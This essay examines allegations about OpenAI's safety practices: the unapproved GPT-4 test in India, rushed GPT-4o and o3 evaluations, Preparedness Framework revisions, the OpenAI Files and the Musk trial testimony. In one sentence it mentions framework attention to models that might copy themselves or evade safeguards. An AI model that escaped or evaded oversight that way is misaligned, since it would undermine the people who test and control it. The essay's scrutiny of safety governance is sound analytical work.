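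In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details from staff discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and said it had dealt with the breach before Aschenbrenner joined. The breach makes general concerns about OpenAI's security more credible, but it does not confirm Saunders's allegation that employees could take the models.

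### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In a 2023 document for the UK government, Microsoft said that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that a model's capabilities determined whether it needed a review. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Toner told the senators that this version had reached tens of thousands of people.

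Kokotajlo, who had heard about the episode from others, had described it in a June 2024 New York Times interview that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely.

Microsoft's account changed over time. In early 2023, it told Semafor, for *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". In June 2024, its spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later admitted that they had. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan mentioned this admission in a letter to Altman in August 2024, so Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without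 users knowing, report claims* is wrong to place it after the New Yorker's article of April 2026.

Microsoft skipped the review, and Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI itself rushed a release, but better evidence that nobody enforced the rule. In the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, an employee asked the board member Tasha McCauley, as she left a meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was "completely ignored". Toner told Hawley that this was one of the safety processes she had in mind when she accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information. In its statement to the New York Times, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms and did not address India.

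### Shorter tests for GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release them. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that safety staff felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a date the leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. One of the three people said that "we basically failed at the process". Toner said at the hearing that the launch came one day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it.

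OpenAI did not dispute the length of the tests. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

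The fallback plan makes the party less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI had fixed the launch date but not which version it would release. The plan is a weaker answer to the complaint that the work was rushed. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, had been warned that it would have little time for its analysis. Saunders had left by then, but he said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before shipping dates.

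*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they had "just days" to evaluate new models. Testers had had six months with GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a tester working on a newer model who thought that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during its development, instead of the final version it released.

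Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* describes the experience of one GPT-4 tester, in which some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. At that pace, a one-week test would have missed them. But a problem that takes two months to discover may take an hour to check for in the next model, once testers know what to look for. OpenAI's defence relied on this kind of time saving. The company said that automation had made its evaluations faster, and that there was no agreed standard for some of the tests its critics wanted, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

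A short test need not lead to an unsafe release. Many of the employees who were dismayed by the GPT-4o schedule expected the model to pass, and OpenAI later rated it a "medium" risk, low enough to release under its rules. Suppose that a new model has a chance *p* of possessing a dangerous ability, and that a hurried test has a chance *m* of missing the ability if it is there. The chance of releasing a dangerous model unawares is then *p* × *m*. If *p* is 1% and *m* is 50%, this comes to 0.5%. If *p* rises to 20% as models improve and the tests remain as hurried, it comes to 10%. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

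The witnesses worried about that second situation. Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI was not being rigorous with its current systems and would need to be once catastrophic harm became possible. At the 2026 trial, Rosie Campbell, formerly of the AGI Readiness team, said that the model in India posed no huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. A company that skips reviews of low-risk models gets no practice in delaying a launch when a delay would be expensive.

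### Changes to OpenAI's release rules

The day before the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, without Altman and with the power to delay a release. In principle, the committee could then overrule a launch date, which is what Toner thought was missing. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee's proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

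OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, days after the Financial Times report. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised its clearer risk categories and its new attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Even so, the clause lets competition, the pressure Toner had described, affect the safety standard itself.

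Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, and he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrow task. Testers use it to find out how dangerous a model could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm. OpenAI did run such tests later that year on gpt-oss, a model that anyone could fine-tune because the company had published its weights.

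OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before it published the new framework, CyberScoop noted. OpenAI said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the company's most capable. For *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the shortened tests, and a spokesperson referred to the new framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so "siloed" that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

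*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave independent organisations early versions of GPT-5, in some cases without the usual safeguards or with access to the model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay testers regardless of what they find. This is a real addition to its internal tests, but the post does not guarantee testers a minimum amount of time, and OpenAI must approve what they publish. Its sample contract also makes the terms confidential, so testers who thought they had too little time might need permission to say so.

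Whether OpenAI would follow its own rules became an urgent question in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved might have reached a risk level at which the framework required OpenAI to pause their development. The company did not pause until August, after the damage was done. In October, House Democrats made an allegation about rushed tests in a letter, much like the complaint Saunders had made two years earlier.

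OpenAI can rewrite its voluntary rules, and both witnesses had asked Congress for firmer measures. Toner wanted mandatory disclosure of test results and incidents, licensed outside auditors, public funding for research on measuring AI, more technical expertise in government, clearer liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers. Saunders also wanted whistleblower protection, along with an independent oversight body and mandatory outside testing before and after release, with the results shared.

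## The OpenAI Files and the later testimony in court

By mid-2025, the complaints about OpenAI were spread across resignation posts, Senate testimony and years of news articles. On 18 June, two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, collected them in *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website and 50-page report. It covers four subjects: the company's restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

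According to the groups' press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the Files draw on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. But Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that the media had already reported much of the information. The Files also include some original research. According to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the source material included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, so they can rely on the Files only as far as the published sources support them.

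The groups want OpenAI to keep its limit on investors' profits, vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and accept oversight strong enough to hold it to its past commitments. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and was planning to remove the cap. The plan matters for safety because it would also change OpenAI's legal duties. In 2019 OpenAI said its structure put the mission ahead of returns for investors. The public benefit corporation it proposed in December 2024 would have to balance the public interest against shareholders' interests, so a manager who wanted to delay a launch would have a weaker argument.

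Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, went beyond the evidence when she said in the press release that Altman had "refused to invest in product safety". OpenAI had paid for safety teams and tests, and the dispute was over whether it paid enough. The Files make a milder claim on their front page, that OpenAI appears to be "deprioritizing safety practices".

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment. Two months later its lawyers sent the Midas Project a subpoena.

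### Who funds the two groups

The two groups state in the Files that they had no funding or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other OpenAI competitor. This statement rules out an obvious conflict of interest but does not identify their funders. On its home page, The Midas Project mentions only public donations and describes most of its campaigners as unpaid volunteers. Tyler Johnston, its founder and sole employee, told Field that it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

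Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $31,000, more than 40% of $75,000, to the Midas Project from Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was also an early investor in Anthropic. The groups' statement is still literally true because Anthropic itself is not the donor, but the connection is relevant to judging their independence.

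The same round included a recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. One donor was therefore supporting both a leading witness against OpenAI and an organisation that collects such witnesses' statements. This makes the two less separate than they look, but it is no reason to think either is dishonest, since people who worry about AI risk tend to fund others who share the worry.

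The other group, the Tech Oversight Project, calls itself "supported by everyday people" on its *About Us* page and names no donors there. Its news page excerpts The Hill's coverage of the group's 2022 launch, which identified its main funders as the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, and the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit led by a co-founder of Facebook. Omidyar Network lists a further $150,000 grant to the group, approved in December 2023.

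OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding the Midas Project. In August 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed the group, demanding the identity of every donor and its documents on OpenAI's governance. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits. Kwon wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, and that this raised "transparency questions". According to Futurism, Johnston replied that the group had never taken money from Musk. The group did start in early 2024, the year of the lawsuit, but the timing is weak evidence of a link.

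OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, according to The Decoder. She had a point about disclosing funding, but OpenAI demanded far more than that. Complying fully would have given the company the Midas Project's confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. By the time Field wrote in October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything, but insurers had refused to cover his organisation.

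### Where the safety claims come from

A collection of 200 sources contains less evidence than its size suggests if many of them repeat claims from the same few people. The table traces six of the Files' claims about safety and secrecy to their public origins.

| Claim | Public origin | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements threatened vested equity | OpenAI's own agreements and incorporation papers, published by Vox | Company documents |
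| Staff had to give up federal whistleblower rewards | A letter from unnamed whistleblowers to the SEC | Anonymous complaint about company documents |
| Safety took "a backseat to shiny products" | Leike's posts on resigning | Signed statement |
| OpenAI was racing recklessly towards AGI | Kokotajlo and others in the New York Times | Named interview |
| OpenAI rushed its safety evaluations | Staff and testers who spoke to the Washington Post and the Financial Times | Anonymous reports |
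| OpenAI hid a 2023 break-in from the public | A New York Times report; Aschenbrenner's podcast interview | Anonymous report and named interview |

The claim about the exit agreements is the best supported of these, because anyone could read the documents and OpenAI apologised for them. The claim about rushed evaluations, which NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI* also mentions, came from anonymous sources, but OpenAI did not dispute that it tested GPT-4o in one week. There is also little doubt that the break-in happened. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), OpenAI kept quiet because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. Whether that was reckless is a judgement about disclosure, from which we can learn little about how much OpenAI spent on security.

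Several entries rely on the same people. The Files' section on safety is headed "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy", a phrase the New York Times used to describe what the insiders behind the June 2024 letter alleged. The heading and the newspaper entry beneath it are therefore one source. Leike's "shiny products" line appears in the Files, in a Fortune (2024) article on compute, and in a Washington Post article on GPT-4o, reprinted in the Sun Journal. The Post article also quotes Saunders, who signed the letter.

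Repetition matters because independent witnesses add up in a way that copies do not. Suppose that a person is twice as likely to make some complaint if it is true as if it is false. Three witnesses who reached it separately multiply the odds in its favour by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Three articles that quote one witness multiply them by 2. (The numbers are invented.)

The Files also quote people from outside this circle. They quote Murati, who was not a safety campaigner, as saying she did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever as saying Altman should not have "the finger on the button". Both quotations come from a May 2025 article in The Atlantic about what the two had told colleagues in 2023. They are about Altman's character, so they do not help establish what safety teams received.

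### The brief by twelve former employees

On 11 April 2025, two months before the Files came out, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to the case, from twelve former OpenAI employees. Musk was suing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped to establish. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, notes that most of the twelve had worked in AI safety and policy. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, who had all signed the 2024 letter, as well as Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell.

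In The Decoder's summary, they argued that OpenAI's nonprofit structure had been essential for attracting people who cared about safety, and that the restructuring would remove important checks on the company. According to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), they recalled Altman telling a staff meeting in late 2020 that nonprofit control was critical to putting safety first. If so, some of them took or kept their jobs partly because of that assurance. Their complaint is that OpenAI broke a promise about who would make decisions, though a nonprofit board can also underfund safety.

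Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his part in the exit agreements. Markov inferred from this that Altman was probably also insincere about OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to prioritising safety research and avoiding a race that could lead to cutting corners. He called the charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. His inference is a reasonable ground for distrust, but lying about the exit agreements would not prove that Altman was insincere about the charter.

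Markov answered the charge of self-interest by telling Goldman that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won and OpenAI's value fell, because a large part of his life savings was still in OpenAI equity. His job at a competitor could bias him the other way, and OpenAI noted in its reply that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The company added that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It did not comment on what Markov had said about Altman.

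Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she then had to decide. The former employees' claims would have to wait for a trial, where OpenAI's lawyers could question whoever made them.

### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to turn the trial into a debate about AI safety, but the subject kept coming up, as The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reported. Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 letter, testified as an expert witness for Musk about the intense competition between AI companies.

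Campbell gave the most direct evidence about safety work. She said people at OpenAI often talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but the company gradually became "more like a product-focused organization". She also worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without the kind of work her disbanded team had done.

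OpenAI's lawyers got two concessions from her. Reporters differed on the one about money. TechCrunch wrote that she accepted that building AGI probably required significant funding. Piedmont Exedra wrote that she accepted the need for computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, and a laboratory could work towards that without building the most powerful models itself. The concession explains why OpenAI needed investors and products, but not how the company divided the resulting compute.

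She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her opinion was awkward for Musk, who had presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose. It does much less to defend OpenAI, because a company can do better than one rival and still do too little about safety.

Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board from 2018 until November 2023, testified in a video deposition that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said Altman had not told them of the decision to launch ChatGPT and had misled another director about whether she wanted to remove Toner from the board. Her account supports Toner's earlier complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes, but the two are not fully independent witnesses because they were colleagues and voted together to dismiss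 Altman.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, through a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted that control to pass to his children. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt also challenged Musk's credibility. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes Savitt as implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. This may well be true of Musk, but it has no bearing on what the board knew.

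David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified about how nonprofit boards should behave. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was not evidence that the incident had happened, because he was responding to the lawyer's assumptions.

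A lawyer for Microsoft asked Schizer whether OpenAI lacked the money for any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer said only that it could have had more. The question was meant to show that commercial success had served the mission, but it also weakens one excuse for neglecting safety. If OpenAI can afford everything its mission requires, then any shortage on its safety teams is a choice. (A stake worth $200 billion in 2026 is not cash, however, and it would not have bought chips for the Superalignment team in 2023.)

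OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late. A claim filed after the legal deadline fails whether or not the accusations are true, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety or misled its board.

### Bias among those who left and those who stayed

People who leave a company and then criticise it are not a random sample of its staff. Imagine 100 employees, of whom 20 think that the company neglects safety. If half of those 20 leave and speak publicly, but only one in twenty of the other 80 does, the public hears from ten critics and four defenders. Critics then make up 71% of the voices, though only 20% of the staff agree with them. (These numbers are invented too.)

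Many of the critics also have political or professional interests. Toner and Saunders asked Congress for regulation, and McCauley told the court that OpenAI's governance failures were a reason for stronger government rules. Leike and Markov went to work for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for staff and customers. But someone who saw a safety process fail would have good reason to campaign for regulation or join a rival afterwards, so these choices are partly a result of the experience the witnesses describe.

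Employees who stay have their own reasons for silence. They may hold equity worth millions, and public criticism could cost them their jobs and lower the value of their shares. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that the subpoenas to nonprofits did not "seem great" and that he was saying so at "possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI kept him and later made him chief futurist. But he was a senior employee criticising a legal tactic, and a junior researcher with a complaint about compute could not count on the same treatment.

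A tester still working on OpenAI's models in April 2025 called the shortened schedule "reckless", and City AM reported that some researchers at the company thought it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. These critics were not justifying a decision to leave, but they spoke anonymously, so nobody can check what they stood to gain.

These biases can badly distort an impression of how many employees think safety gets too little priority, or of how much would be enough. But they make little difference to the text of an exit agreement, which is the same whether a loyal or an embittered employee gives it to a reporter.
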